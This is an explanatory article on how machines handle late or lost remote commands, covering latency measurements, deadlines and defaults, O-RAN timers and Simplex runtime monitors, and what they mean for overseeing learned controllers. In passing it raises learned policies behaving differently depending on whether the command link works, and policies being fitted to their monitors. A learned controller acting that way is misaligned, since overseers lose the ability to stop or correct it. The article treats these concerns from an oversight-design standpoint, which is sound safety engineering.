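# Local fallback when remote commands stall: what cellular and aviation control offer for the oversight of learned controllers

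## Remote commands, deadlines and learned controllers

Remote operation is the control or supervision of a machine from a distance over a communication link, called the command link. Rail yards use it to move locomotives, survey firms use it to fly drones, and robotaxi companies use it to help cars in situations they cannot resolve alone. The remote overseer is the person or system at the far end of the link, who may approve, correct or stop the machine. A stall is a period in which messages arrive late or not at all, whatever the cause. Designers have to decide in advance how long the machine waits for a message and what it does if none arrives. Cellular engineers and aviation authorities have worked out answers for their own equipment, but it is much less clear whether those answers also work for a machine whose controller was trained.

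### Where the time goes

When someone drives a car from an office, a camera films the road, software compresses the video, and the network carries it to a screen. The driver looks, decides and turns a steering wheel. The network then carries the command back to the car, where a motor turns the car's wheels.

In *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026) timed every part of this loop except the human operator. They attached motion sensors to the steering wheels in the office and the car, lit a small lamp in front of the car's camera as soon as the car's steering wheel moved, and recorded when the lamp appeared on the operator's screen. Over a commercial 5G network in Luxembourg, with the car parked, the loop took 499 milliseconds (ms) on average.

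| Stage | Average delay (ms) |
| --- | --- |
| Reading the operator's steering wheel | 5 |
| Preparing and unpacking the command | 20 |
| Network, office to car | 10 |
| Turning the car's steering | about 270 |
| Camera | about 120 |
| Preparing the video | 39 |
| Network, car to office | 15 |
| Decoding the video | 11 |
| Screen | 8 |

The network accounts for about 25 ms, or 5%, of the total delay. The camera and steering figures are less certain than the rest because they were estimated by subtracting everything measurable from the total. A faster network would barely help this car on an ordinary day, but the network still matters because it sometimes performs much worse than usual.

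The table omits the delay added by the human operator, which is hard to estimate because it depends on the other delays. In a simulated task reported in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), operators took longer to reach a target 2 cm across when up to 200 ms of delay was added to the robot's control chain. They overshot, waited for the picture to catch up, and then corrected.

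Remote commands can also be late because the people who send them have a backlog, which a faster radio link would not clear. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco and put out its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog and delayed replies. According to the city's transportation authority, SFCTA, more than 1,500 of the driverless cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes.

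### Average delay and worst delay

Latency is the time a message takes to arrive, and jitter is the variation in latency from one message to the next. A lost message never arrives. During an outage, no messages get through, and they are either lost or queued until the link returns.

Delay varies even on a good mobile link. In earlier tests on the Luxembourg car, Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues (2025) measured an average round trip of 47 ms for a command and its reply, with occasional peaks of 80 or even 120 ms (*5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*). The car's steering could lag the operator's by as much as 750 ms.

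Satellite links show the pattern more sharply. In *Statistical Characterization and Prediction of E2E Latency over LEO Satellite Networks*, Casparsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026) sent a small packet over Starlink every 2 ms. They model the delay on the satellite path as the sum of propagation (the signal's travel time), processing, queueing and handover, which is the extra delay when the system moves a terminal to another satellite or ground station. Handovers are scheduled on a 15-second cycle. Latency jumps for about the first 140 ms and the last 75 ms of each cycle, with an average peak 74 ms above the mean, and is fairly steady in between. *Media-over-Multipath-QUIC for Realtime Video Applications* (2026) reports timings for 103 such reconfigurations, with a median of 58 ms and a maximum of 172 ms, so a machine that can wait 200 ms would not be affected by them.

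*Robust Live Streaming over LEO Satellite Constellations* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports 3,755 Starlink outages over three months in 2023. About 87% lasted less than two seconds, but 2.7%, or about a hundred, could last more than five seconds, and the longest lasted 31. These figures are old for a network that keeps changing, but long outages still occurred in October 2024. *CosmicDancePro* (2026) reports that outages of 15 to 30 seconds recurred for hours during that month's solar storm.

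An average hides such gaps almost completely. Suppose a link has one 31-second outage a day and holds messages until it ends. A message sent at a random moment has a chance of 31 in 86,400 of falling into the outage, and then waits 15.5 seconds on average. The outage therefore adds

31/86,400 × 15.5 s ≈ 0.006 s

to the day's average delay. That is 6 ms, less than the screen contributes in the table above. Casparsen and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile, the delay that 99 messages in 100 stay under, and for most uses it is a much better guide than the mean. It would hardly register this outage either.

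A safety case, the documented argument that a machine is acceptably safe, has to hold even when a safety-critical message is the one that stalls. A car at 30 km/h travels about 4 metres during a half-second delay and about 260 metres during a 31-second delay. The designer also cannot assume that long stalls will happen at harmless moments. In San Francisco, the same event caused the cars to send requests and slowed the replies.

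### Deadlines and defaults

ETSI's *Service requirements for cyber-physical control applications in vertical domains* (2024), the European edition of the 5G standard for controlling physical equipment, defines communication as deterministic if its latency stays within a given threshold. The public links described above do not meet that threshold for every message, so the time limit has to come from a local clock.

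A deadline is the longest time the local side waits for a remote message before it acts by itself. If the link's delay is D and the deadline is T, the wait is the smaller of D and T, so even in a ten-minute stall the local side waits only T seconds. In *Quantitative Analysis of UAV Intrusion Mitigation for Border Security in 5G*, Upadhyay, Emran and colleagues (2025) simulated a two-second deadline on a link that averaged 30 ms but dropped out for five to ten seconds at a time. The cellular standards body 3GPP uses a related quantity, survival time, which is how long an application may continue without an expected message. The machine's default on silence is what it does when the deadline passes. It can continue, halt, or carry out some set action.

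The alerter in a locomotive cab has all these parts. Movements of the throttle, brakes, horn or bell reset a timer. If the timer runs out, an alarm sounds, and if the driver still does not respond, the brakes bring the train to a stop, as the federal definition reprinted by CustomsMobile requires. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2013) sets the timer by a formula:

T = 2400 / v

where T is in seconds and v is the speed in miles per hour. At 60 mph the driver has 40 seconds, at 30 mph 80 seconds. Either way the train covers two thirds of a mile, so the rule is really a limit on distance. (It allows ten seconds' tolerance, and below 20 mph the interval is about two minutes regardless.)

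The driver's movements serve as a heartbeat, a message sent at regular intervals to show that the sender and the link are working, although the movements are less regular. If they stop, the default is to brake. A stationary train is normally in a safe state, a condition in which a machine can remain without causing harm. The brake mechanism acts as a fallback controller, a simple local controller that takes over from the main one. Braking only helps if enough clear track remains. The states from which the fallback can still keep the machine safe form the recoverable set, and a deadline is short enough only if the machine is still in that set when the deadline expires.

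Train brakes are also the standard example of a fail-safe design, which goes to a safe state when something breaks. A drop in air pressure applies the brakes, as the Federal Register (1997) explains, so a burst hose stops the train. An aeroplane in cruise cannot stop and wait, so its flight controls have to be fail-operational, meaning that they keep working after a fault, perhaps with reduced function.

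A heartbeat detects failure only in what it measures. In East Germany, some train drivers fell asleep while the pedal of their vigilance device still registered as pressed. After serious accidents, the railway added a light that came on at random times and had to be acknowledged by the driver. US rules for radio-controlled locomotives, as published by FindLaw, set separate time limits for the radio link and the operator. If the radio signal is lost, the locomotive must apply full service braking and cut its pulling power within five seconds. The operator must also reset an alertness switch at least once a minute or the train brakes, which covers the case where the operator is unconscious but the radio still works.

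### What silence means

How a machine should treat a missing message depends on what kind of message it was.

An order to act is an instruction such as "steer left" or "fetch the next pallet". When no order arrives, the machine has no fresh instruction. In remote driving, orders come in a steady stream (the Luxembourg car expects one every 10 ms), so a gap is noticeable at once. Where orders are rare, the machine can't distinguish a dead link from an overseer who has nothing to ask for.

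An approval is a reply to a request from the machine, like the confirmations the Waymo cars requested. The machine can start a timer when it sends the request. If no reply comes, the request is still open. The request or the reply may have been lost, or nobody may have responded yet. Under the ETSI standard, the sender of an industrial alarm repeats it or starts a failure response if no acknowledgement arrives within a preset monitoring time. The cautious default is not to take the action awaiting approval, which is fine for a warehouse robot at a closed door but much worse for a car already stopped in a junction.

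An unrequested order to stop is the hardest of these. It can come at any time, so the machine has no moment from which to count a deadline. The overseer rarely sends one, and silence nearly always means that all is well. If the link drops a stop order, the machine receives nothing, just as it would if none had been sent. A heartbeat partly solves this, because a run of missing beats reveals the stall, but it does not reveal whether a stop order was lost.

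A machine that acts on missing heartbeats can halt needlessly. On the Starlink connection that Fang and colleagues measured, the chance of at least one outage in any given hour was about 80%, so a machine that halted at every gap would have halted in most hours of the day. A five-second deadline would have kept it running through all but the longest 2.7% of gaps, but would also have let it run for up to five seconds after a real stop order was lost.

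### Learned policies

All of this applies to any machine that receives commands over a link. A learned controller is one built on a learned policy, which is a rule for choosing actions that was produced by training rather than written by hand. Training typically starts with a neural network, a mathematical function with very many adjustable values, and changes those values over many examples or simulated trials until the network's outputs score well. The finished policy turns camera images, speeds and commands into actions.

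Tests give a fair idea of what the policy will do in conditions like those of its training, but a much poorer idea of what it will do elsewhere. Training shaped the policy's outputs only for the inputs it included, and nobody can work out the other outputs by reading the policy's parameter values. Engineers call the mismatch between training and use distribution shift. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, point out that a model's strong benchmark scores do not establish that the system around it fails safely under such a shift. Formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program has some property, could in principle show this, but they report severe scaling problems when engineers apply it directly to large models. It is also often unclear which property to prove.

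A stall may well itself be a distribution shift for a learned controller. If the policy was trained on a link that never failed, a stall will give it a stale command or a blank input. An engineer can find and check the code that handles a missing command in a hand-written controller, but can learn how the policy responds only by testing it.

The question is whether a deadline and a default fixed in advance still work when a learned policy runs the machine and the late message is an instruction from its overseers, such as an order to stop. Advocates of runtime assurance would let the policy run under a monitor that hands control to a verified fallback controller before safety is lost. The aviation view is that the aircraft itself should enforce a limit on the delay and, once it has declared a lost link (treating its command link as gone), follow a contingency plan agreed beforehand. Others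 want expiring permission, meaning authority to act that lapses unless the overseer renews it, so that the machine stops if no renewal arrives. Sceptics distrust any fallback that the policy can respond to, because a learned policy may behave differently depending on the state of the link.

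## How cellular networks act locally when a command is late

Mobile operators run thousands of base stations from a few central sites. Each station handles the radio traffic in its own area, or cell, while central computers, called the core network, control who can connect and coordinate the stations. A link called the backhaul connects each station to the core. It is usually fibre in towns, but a remote station may depend on a satellite, in which case some of the core's commands will arrive late.

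### A drone and a two-second deadline

Upadhyay and colleagues simulate stations of this kind on a border. An unregistered drone with a cellular modem flies into a protected corridor that three base stations cover. The network responds with a lockdown, which ties the drone's modem to the station serving it, preventing handovers (transfers of a connection from one station to the next). A lockdown limits what the drone can do with the network but does not bring the drone down.

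The network detects the drone from its own radio measurements. A phone on the ground receives strong signals from only a few stations, but a drone at altitude has a clear line of sight to many, so its connection tends to jump between them and its signal strength swings. The detector checks a sliding 20-second window for either three handovers between stations or a large variation in signal strength with at least three strong neighbouring stations in range. If the pattern persists for 3 seconds and the device is not on the list of authorised users, the detector flags it as an intruder. The only authorised user in the model is a ground patrol that moves along the corridor.

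A remote command centre must then order the lockdown. The model delivers the order immediately over a ground backhaul. The order takes 30 ms on average over the satellite, with 10 ms of jitter, and nothing gets through during outages. Outages start at random, at an average rate of 0.01, 0.02 or 0.05 per second, and each lasts 5 seconds, or 10 seconds in the stress tests. In the runs with a local fallback, the station waits 2 seconds for the order and then imposes the lockdown itself.

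The team tried five speeds from 6 to 18 m/s and five altitudes from 60 to 180 m. For each of the 25 combinations, they ran every scenario with 20 random seeds, and each run covered 200 seconds.

The fallback kept the delay between detection and lockdown to at most 2 seconds, even when the outage lasted 10 seconds. Without it, the delay grew with the length of the outage. The team had expected the drone to cause trouble by switching between stations during the delay, but it made essentially no extra handovers with or without the fallback. The patrol's device changed stations about as often as it did in a network with only ground links.

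How often would the deadline matter? If outages start at rate λ and last d seconds, a detection avoids them only if none began in the previous d seconds. The chance that a detection falls in an outage is therefore

1 − e^(−λd)

If outages last 5 seconds each and begin at a rate of 0.05 per second, the chance that one is under way at a given moment is 1 − e^(−0.25), or about 22%. At 0.01 per second, it is about 5%. The station reaches its deadline only if more than 2 seconds of the outage remain, so an outage must have begun within the previous 3 seconds. At the highest rate, 0.05 per second, the chance of that is 1 − e^(−0.15), or about 14%.

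Roughly six detections in seven never reach the deadline, so the median delay should be much the same with or without it. The deadline helps when the delay would otherwise be long. A drone at 18 m/s covers 180 m during a 10-second outage, but only 36 m in 2 seconds.

### How far the result goes

The cap follows from how a deadline works, so it is not really a finding. The side effects are more interesting, but the study's design also determines some of them in advance.

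The patrol is on the list of authorised users, so the detector can never flag it, and the model contains no other innocent user. A false lockdown therefore does no harm in the model. A real border would have unlisted phones, and a hiker on a ridge might have a clear view of as many stations as a drone does. The model's command centre also never refuses a lockdown, so its order adds no information to what the station already has, and acting without it can't be a mistake. If human operators rejected, say, one alarm in ten, the fallback would impose some lockdowns that they would have stopped, and the study doesn't estimate how much harm those would do.

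The simulator advances in half-second steps, so it cannot resolve a 30 ms delay. This hardly matters for outages of 5 or 10 seconds, but the study provides little evidence about a healthy link.

The outages are also far more frequent, at 36 to 180 an hour, compared with fewer than two an hour on the Starlink connection that Fang and colleagues measured. Upadhyay and colleagues made the outages long on purpose as a stress test. On a link like the Starlink one, where most outages were shorter than the deadline, the fallback would act on fewer than one detection in a thousand. It would still be worth having because it adds little overhead, but operators would almost never see it run and would have to test it deliberately.

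I would put more weight on a result that the paper mentions only in passing.

In the simulation, the drone rarely entered a no-fly zone, and the number of violations did not differ significantly between scenarios. The fallback made the lockdown faster but did not measurably reduce intrusions. The drone also flies farther during detection than during the wait for the order. At 18 m/s, it covers 54 m in the 3 seconds for which the suspicious pattern must persist, compared with 36 m during the 2-second deadline.

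For other uses of the pattern, the most important feature is that the alarm starts at the station's end of the link. The station can start its clock when it detects the drone, and silence after that means an order is overdue. If the command centre had spotted the drone by radar instead, the station would have had no sign that a lockdown order was due, which is the same problem that an unrequested order to stop raises.

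### Continue or halt

The same pattern appears in a standard for commercial networks. The O-RAN Alliance, an industry group, writes specifications that let operators combine radio equipment from different vendors. In its design, a node is a base station or part of one, and a separate computer, the near-real-time controller, steers many nodes at once. The controller runs applications, some built on learned policies, that adjust the nodes' decisions on a timescale of 10 ms to 1 second. ETSI's *E2 interface* (2024) describes the principles of the link between controller and node, and a companion volume with the same main title, ETSI's *E2 interface* (2024), defines the messages.

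A service called INSERT lets the controller intervene in a decision that the node is about to make. With a handover as the example, it works like this:

1. The controller installs a subscription on the node in advance. The subscription specifies a trigger (the node is about to hand a phone over to another cell), a waiting time called Time to Wait, and a default, which is either Continue or Halt.
2. When the trigger occurs, the node suspends the handover, stores the state of the call and starts the timer.
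3. The node sends the controller the details, with an identifier for the suspended handover.
4. If a command with that identifier arrives in time, the node cancels the timer and proceeds as the command directs.
5. If the timer expires first, the node applies the default. Under Continue, it retrieves the stored state and completes the handover as it would have done without the controller. Under Halt, it aborts the handover.

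The standard defines 17 values for Time to Wait, from 1 ms to 60 seconds. The remote side sets both the waiting time and the default while the link is working, so the node only has to apply them when the link fails.

Halt is sometimes the riskier choice. If a phone is moving out of range, aborting its handover leaves it on a fading signal, and the call may drop. Continue gives the phone an ordinary handover that may be slightly worse than the one the controller would have picked. Halt might well be safer for a procedure that could overload a neighbouring cell. The standard leaves the choice to whoever writes the subscription.

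Neither default reproduces the missing command. The station in the drone study could reproduce a missing command because only one order was possible. A handover command could specify any of several cells, and the node cannot determine which. The controller can get closer to the drone arrangement by using another service, POLICY, to install a rule that the node applies at every trigger without waiting for a command. This removes the delay, but the controller can no longer review individual cases.

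If the command arrives after the timer has expired, ETSI requires the node to reject it with a failure message, and one of the listed causes is "Control timer expired". The node rejects the command because it responds to a request about a call whose state has since changed. The failure message also keeps the controller from planning around a change that never happened. The controller retains its authority over the node and can still send a new command that does not refer to the suspended handover.

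A rule like this would suit a late correction to a steering decision but would be bad for an order to stop, which is usually still worth obeying late.

The standard also requires the node to work independently and keep serving phones if the controller or the link fails, though ETSI accepts that some extra services may disappear. "Continue" is a tolerable default largely because the node falls back on a way of working that never needed the controller.

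### Choosing the waiting time

A deadline can be too short or too long, and either error can cause problems in registration, the exchange by which a phone joins a 5G network. The phone starts a 15-second timer when it sends its request, and the attempt fails if neither an acceptance nor a rejection arrives before the timer expires. The core network runs its own 6-second timers while it waits for the phone's replies during the same exchange.

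*NAS Timers for Non-Terrestrial Networks* (Liu and Hu, 2026) explains how the standard adapts these timers to satellites. For medium and geostationary orbits, the 15-second value rises to 27 seconds and the 6-second value to 11. Low-orbit satellites such as Starlink's keep the normal values. The phone and the core select their values when the procedure starts and keep them until it ends or restarts, even if the route changes. In 2026 the standards group postponed a proposal to update running timers when a phone moves between orbits.

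The 15-second timer covers the time a request spends queueing in the core as well as the delay of the low-orbit link, which is only tens of milliseconds. Liu and Hu simulated thousands of phones registering at the same moment through a chain of satellites and a single ground gateway. Each phone could make five attempts, with 10 seconds between them.

| Phones registering at once | 15-second timers that expired | Phones that registered |
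| --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 | 41% | 100% |
| 4,000 | 83% | 61% |
| 5,000 | 99.8% | 0.8% |

No messages were lost in these runs. The timers expired while valid replies were still on their way or waiting in a queue. After each expiry the phone tried again or, after the fifth, failed to register. Phones with a long satellite route did worst. At 4,000 phones, none whose signal crossed eight links between satellites registered.

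The simulation also included two ways of setting the timers to suit the conditions. One gave all phones a common value based on the load, and the other calculated a value for each phone from its route and expected place in the queue. Every phone registered at all three loads under both methods. With the common value, 22 to 23% of the timers still expired, but none expired with the individual values.

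The advantage reversed when messages were actually lost. With 3,000 phones and the heaviest loss setting, 40% of phones registered under the standard timers and 29% under either alternative, probably because the standard's shorter timers in the core make it resend lost messages sooner. Even so, a phone using the standard timers took 115 seconds to determine that registration had failed (five waits of 15 seconds and four pauses of 10 seconds).

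A timer expires the same way whether a reply is slow or lost, so a setting that helps with one will hurt with the other. That trade-off holds even though Hu helped devise both alternatives and 5,000 phones registering at once is an extreme case. Queues also matter for remote oversight. Waymo's cars in San Francisco were waiting for replies from a backlogged team, and a deadline based only on the radio delay would have expired for many of them at about the same time.

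### Counting missed messages

The deadlines discussed so far apply to a single reply. A remotely driven machine receives a stream of commands, and missing one may not matter, so the relevant limit is how many it can miss in a row.

The percentage of commands that arrive on time is a poor measure because it doesn't show whether the late ones are consecutive. The car in Luxembourg is meant to receive a steering command every 10 ms, or 360,000 an hour. If 99% of them arrive on time, 3,600 are late, and if those are consecutive, the car goes 36 seconds without a valid command.

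An (m,k)-firm deadline rules this out. It requires at least m of any k consecutive messages to arrive on time. With m = k = 1, every message must meet its deadline. With m = 1 and k = 3, two misses in a row are acceptable but a third is not. For m = 1 and a message every P seconds, the longest gap between the due times of two punctual messages is

k × P

This is a close relative of the survival time that 3GPP specifies.

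In *An (m, k)-firm Elevation Policy for Weakly Hard Real-Time*, Egger, Laidig and colleagues (2025) built a network fallback around the rule. Factory networks often send messages in reserved time slots, and their switches discard late messages to keep them from disturbing other traffic. Under the policy, engineers mark certain messages in each stream as protected, for example every third one. When a protected message reaches a switch late, the switch gives it the highest priority for the rest of its route. Engineers fix the marks in advance because a switch has no record of what other switches have discarded. Otherwise, two switches could each discard one message and follow the rule locally, but together break it.

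The team tested the policy on an inverted pendulum, a pole that a moving cart has to keep upright. Every 75 ms, a wired network carried sensor readings to a computer that calculated the cart's next movement. The network added delays taken from 5G measurements, and every 5 seconds it made ten messages in a row late. The team ran each setting from k = 1 to k = 10 for an hour in total, with m fixed at 1.

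The median tilt of the pole was about the same at every setting. The worst tilt stayed below 2 degrees at k = 2 but grew with k, and above k = 6 the pendulum began to fall. By the formula above, the pendulum could stay upright through a gap of 450 ms (6 × 75) but not reliably through one of 525 ms.

The limit of six is specific to this pendulum and this controller. It in effect measures the recoverable set in missed messages. The designer of another machine would have to find the corresponding number by analysis or testing, and a local controller could then count missed messages and take over before reaching that number.

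The policy cannot compensate for an outage, because a switch can only speed up a message that has already reached it. Egger and colleagues point out that no guarantee is possible once the radio delay alone exceeds the deadline. In their simulation, a stream with a 20 ms deadline could tolerate radio delays of up to 19.2 ms, which is close to the theoretical maximum but far shorter than a 5-second gap.

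### A second link

A machine with two modems can try another network before acting alone. For *Experimental Evaluation of Multi-Connectivity Strategies for Reliable Low-Latency Uplink Communications* (2026), Alvarez-Merino, Ramirez-Arroyo and colleagues drove a car connected to two Danish 5G operators around a rural loop of about 12 km. They recorded the delay of every packet on both networks, then replayed the recordings to compare strategies. The figures below are for data sent from the car at 4 megabits per second, a typical rate for video.

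| Strategy | Delay that 99% of packets stay under | Packets lost or over 800 ms late | Extra traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First operator only | 1,952 ms | 2.8% | none |
| Second operator only | at least 10 s | 8.8% | none |
| Switch operator when delay is high | 1,099 ms | 1.4% | none |
| Send duplicates when the first link is poor | 191 ms | 0.005% | 23% |
| Send duplicates always | 185 ms | 0.004% | 100% |

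Switching halves the number of very late packets, but some delays still exceed a second. The controller has to detect the problem before it can switch, and by then it has already sent some packets over the bad link. It may also switch to a worse link. When the trigger was weak signal strength instead of high delay, the share of very late packets rose to 3.1%, more than with no switching, because the second operator's coverage was poorer. Duplication avoids this risk because the receiver uses whichever copy arrives first.

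Links from two operators may not be independent. On the rural route, every station the second operator used was on a site shared with the first, and Alvarez-Merino and colleagues warn that shared sites make simultaneous problems more likely. In their own recordings, however, both copies of a packet were very late only 0.004% of the time, compared with the roughly 0.25% (2.8% of 8.8%) expected if very late packets had occurred independently on the two networks. Still, one route provides little evidence about rare events, and a power cut at a shared site could easily cut off both operators at once.

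A second link also doesn't help when the far end is slow to reply. It makes stalls less frequent, but the machine still needs a deadline and a default for those that remain.

### Why local action works in these networks

Each of these timers starts from an event at the waiting end: the station detects a drone, the node suspends a handover, or the phone sends a request. In a regular stream, the schedule replaces this event because each message has a due time. None of these mechanisms handles an unprompted command.

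Mistakes also do relatively little harm. If a station locks the wrong device to a cell, the operator can release the device when the link returns. A badly timed handover may drop a call, but the caller can redial. Engineers can therefore choose a short deadline and accept some unnecessary local actions. They would have to be much more careful if the local action were an emergency stop on a motorway.

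The fallback is separate from the system it restrains. In the drone study, the timer runs in the base station, and the drone cannot lengthen it. If the timer and the default were part of the drone's flight software, the guarantee would depend on that software behaving as intended, a dependence the lockdown is meant to avoid.

The biggest difference between an O-RAN network and a learned policy under remote oversight is where the complex part runs. In an O-RAN network, the sophisticated applications run on the remote controller, so a node that loses the link still has the simpler procedures that engineers wrote and tested before connecting it. A learned policy is hard to check and runs on the machine itself, so a stall leaves it without the people or systems that were supposed to correct it. To follow the cellular pattern, the machine would also need something simpler on board that could take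 over.

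## The case for a verified local controller

For about 25 years, control engineers have built machines with a simpler controller on board, an approach they call runtime assurance. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) traces the best-known version, the Simplex architecture, to work by Seto and Sha.

Engineers can use a learned policy without verifying it if they verify the fallback and the rule for switching to it, which are both small and deterministic. Al-Eryani writes that when a learned policy adjusts a mobile network, its decision may have to take effect within 10 ms, which leaves no time to examine the reasons for it. Al-Eryani considers this use of a verified fallback, called runtime assurance, close to the only workable approach for such fast control loops.

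If a verified local controller works, a stalled command link need not be dangerous. Orders to change the machine's route or cancel its task will still arrive late, but the machine can avoid a collision without receiving a message. Like the timer in the drone study, the controller is on the machine's side of the link and outside the learned policy.

### How Simplex works

A Simplex machine runs in short, fixed time steps. In each step:

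1. The learned controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the action would lead to one step later.
3. If that state is in the recoverable set, the machine carries out the action.
4. If it is not, the monitor discards the action and the fallback controller takes over.

The monitor has to switch one step early because the fallback can guarantee nothing once the machine has left the recoverable set.

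Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define that set exactly. Let f(s, a) be the state that follows when the machine takes action a in state s, and let β(s) be the action the fallback would choose. The recoverable set R is the largest set that contains no unsafe state and has this property:

if s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is in R

The monitor must switch whenever the proposed action a would put f(s, a) outside R.

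The machine starts in R and stays there at each step. The monitor accepts an action only after checking that the result is in R, and a fallback action keeps the machine in R by definition. The machine therefore never reaches an unsafe state, even if the learned controller is badly trained or picks actions at random. This argument depends on accurate measurements, a correct prediction and a fallback that has a safe action available, and a real machine may lack any of these.

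Phan and colleagues tried the design on a simulated rover that had to reach a target in a field of obstacles. The fallback starts by braking as hard as possible. From the rover's top speed of 0.8 m/s, braking at 1.6 m/s² stops it in 0.2 m. The team added 0.2 m of clearance and 0.01 m for gaps between the distance sensors, so at top speed the rover is recoverable as long as the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 m away.

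They also simulated an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. An excessive dose can't be undone, and the fallback can only turn off the pump. The monitor therefore has to reject the dose before the pump delivers it, by simulating how the patient's blood sugar would change with the pump off.

In the original Simplex design, the fallback keeps control until someone re-enables the advanced controller by hand. That suits close oversight, but a machine on a bad link could wait a long time. Phan and colleagues return control automatically once the machine is well clear of danger. Their rover must be at least 0.81 m from every obstacle before the learned controller regains control. The gap between 0.41 and 0.81 m keeps control from switching back and forth between the two controllers.

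The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs and held control for an average of about 16 seconds in each of them. During that time, the team retrained the learned controller and penalised it heavily for unrecoverable proposals. They then tested it without the fallback from 1,000 starting points. Before the retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable action in 100 of these runs, and afterwards in 8. It also reached the target more often, in 970 runs instead of 865. (Retraining of this kind fits the policy to its monitor, which is one of the things that worries sceptics.)

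### Computing the deadline

The recoverable set also determines how long a machine can wait for a message. Suppose a warehouse robot asks a remote overseer for permission to go through a door d metres ahead. Until permission arrives, the door counts as an obstacle. The robot is moving at speed v and can brake at rate a, so it needs v²/2a metres to stop. If it holds its speed for T seconds while it waits, it covers another vT metres. It stops in time only if

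vT + v²/2a ≤ d

and the longest it can wait is therefore

T = (d − v²/2a) / v

At 2 m/s, with braking of 1 m/s², the robot needs 2 m to stop. If the door is 5 m away, the robot can travel 3 m before braking, so it can wait at most 1.5 seconds for a command. With the two-second deadline from the drone study, it would travel 4 m before braking and hit the door at about 1.4 m/s.

The answer changes quickly with speed. For the same door and the same brakes:

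| Speed (m/s) | Distance needed to stop (m) | Longest safe wait (s) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 2.5 | 3.1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.17 |

Above about 3.2 m/s, the robot could not stop in time even if it braked at once.

The deadline therefore has to be computed from the machine's state and recomputed as that state changes. A fixed deadline limits the speed at which the machine can safely move, which its designer may not notice. At this distance, a two-second deadline is safe only up to about 1.7 m/s.

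The formula is equivalent to T = d/v − v/2a. The alerter rule for US locomotives has only the first term, so it does not account for the train's braking distance.

The robot should also slow down while it waits. If it starts braking gently as soon as it sends its request, and settles at 1 m/s, it can wait about 4 seconds in all, compared with 1.5 seconds at a steady 2 m/s. Slowing down is a third option besides continuing and halting, and the robot can do it without instruction from the overseer.

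The safe wait of 1.5 seconds depends on the robot holding its speed, which a learned policy doesn't guarantee. If the policy could accelerate at 1 m/s² during the wait, the robot would be closer to the door and moving faster when the fallback took over, and the safe wait would drop to 0.65 seconds. A designer can avoid this by having the monitor cap the speed as well.

Any delay in the fallback also shortens the deadline. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, the robot has 1.2 seconds left. In Al-Eryani's version of the condition, the machine must stay inside the recoverable set throughout the worst movement possible during the total delay, which includes the time the monitor needs to estimate the machine's state. A monitor that estimates the state from five measurements taken 50 ms apart is working with a state that is 200 ms old.

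Finally, the robot needs a value for d, and its sensors limit what it can assume. The sensors on Phan and colleagues' rover reach 2 m, so even on open ground the rover can count on only 2 m being clear. At top speed, it could therefore wait just under 2 seconds for a message. If the overseer has noticed something the sensors missed, the true d may be much smaller than the robot's value, and the computed deadline will be too long.

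For a machine that has to balance or fly, the stability of its controller limits how much delay it can tolerate, as it did for the pendulum Egger and colleagues tested. Seisa, Pagliari and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Deployment of a 5G-Connected Edge-Controlled Aerial Robot*, flew a drone in a working mine in northern Sweden while a server at the site calculated its rotation rates and thrust. The flight is stable as long as the round trip, including the server's computing time, stays below a limit that depends on the controller. The mine's own 5G network delayed messages to the server by at most 34 ms and messages to the drone by at most 27 ms. Seisa and colleagues conclude that the system was within its limit, but they report neither the limit nor the computing time, so it is unclear how much delay the drone could have tolerated.

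### Fitting the check into the control period

The monitor's own calculations take time too. Belter and Głąbowski (2026), in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, state the constraint as a sum:

T_decision + T_assurance + T_enforcement ≤ T_control

The learned controller must make a decision, and the system must check and enforce it, within one control period. If the period is 10 ms, and the decision takes 6 ms and enforcement takes 2 ms, the check must finish in the remaining 2 ms.

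A monitor can quickly check one action against a few limits, but checking whether several controllers will interfere with each other takes longer, because ten controllers already form 45 pairs. Belter and Głąbowski suggest doing only the essential checks before each action and running the deeper analysis in parallel, so that its results are ready for later actions. If the monitor cannot resolve a conflict between two controllers by its deadline, it defaults to rejecting the lower-priority action and letting the other proceed. They have not yet measured how well this proposal works.

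According to *Intelligence as a Founding Principle* (2026), O-RAN designers consider how soon an action must take effect, and what measurements and computing power it needs, when they choose whether to put a control function in the radio node, the near-real-time controller or a slower central controller. A fallback that must act within a fraction of a second, whatever the state of the link, belongs on the machine.

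Measurements on a small delivery robot suggest that the check can be very fast if engineers do the difficult calculations beforehand. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) built a Simplex monitor for a robot that must stay within 1 m of its planned path. For each fallback controller, they calculated in advance the positions and headings from which it could safely return the robot to the path, for many curvatures. This took about 100 minutes per fallback on a laptop. While the robot drives, the monitor only has to look up the results for the bend ahead.

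Over 81,749 decisions, the monitor took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, both well within the 50 ms control period. But the worst case is almost 150 times the average, and Jäger and colleagues have not yet explained the gap. A safety case would need a proven upper limit, because these measurements don't rule out a slower decision.

Al-Eryani's companion paper on the delay budget for radio networks covers how long a monitor may take once it has a correct estimate of the state, and how many learned applications one control loop can host. The number of applications matters because each one added leaves less time to check the others.

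### Acting too soon

A local controller can also act too early. Each action takes time to show up in the measurements, and a controller that acts again before then is responding to outdated readings. People make the same mistake in an unfamiliar shower when they keep turning the tap before the hot water arrives.

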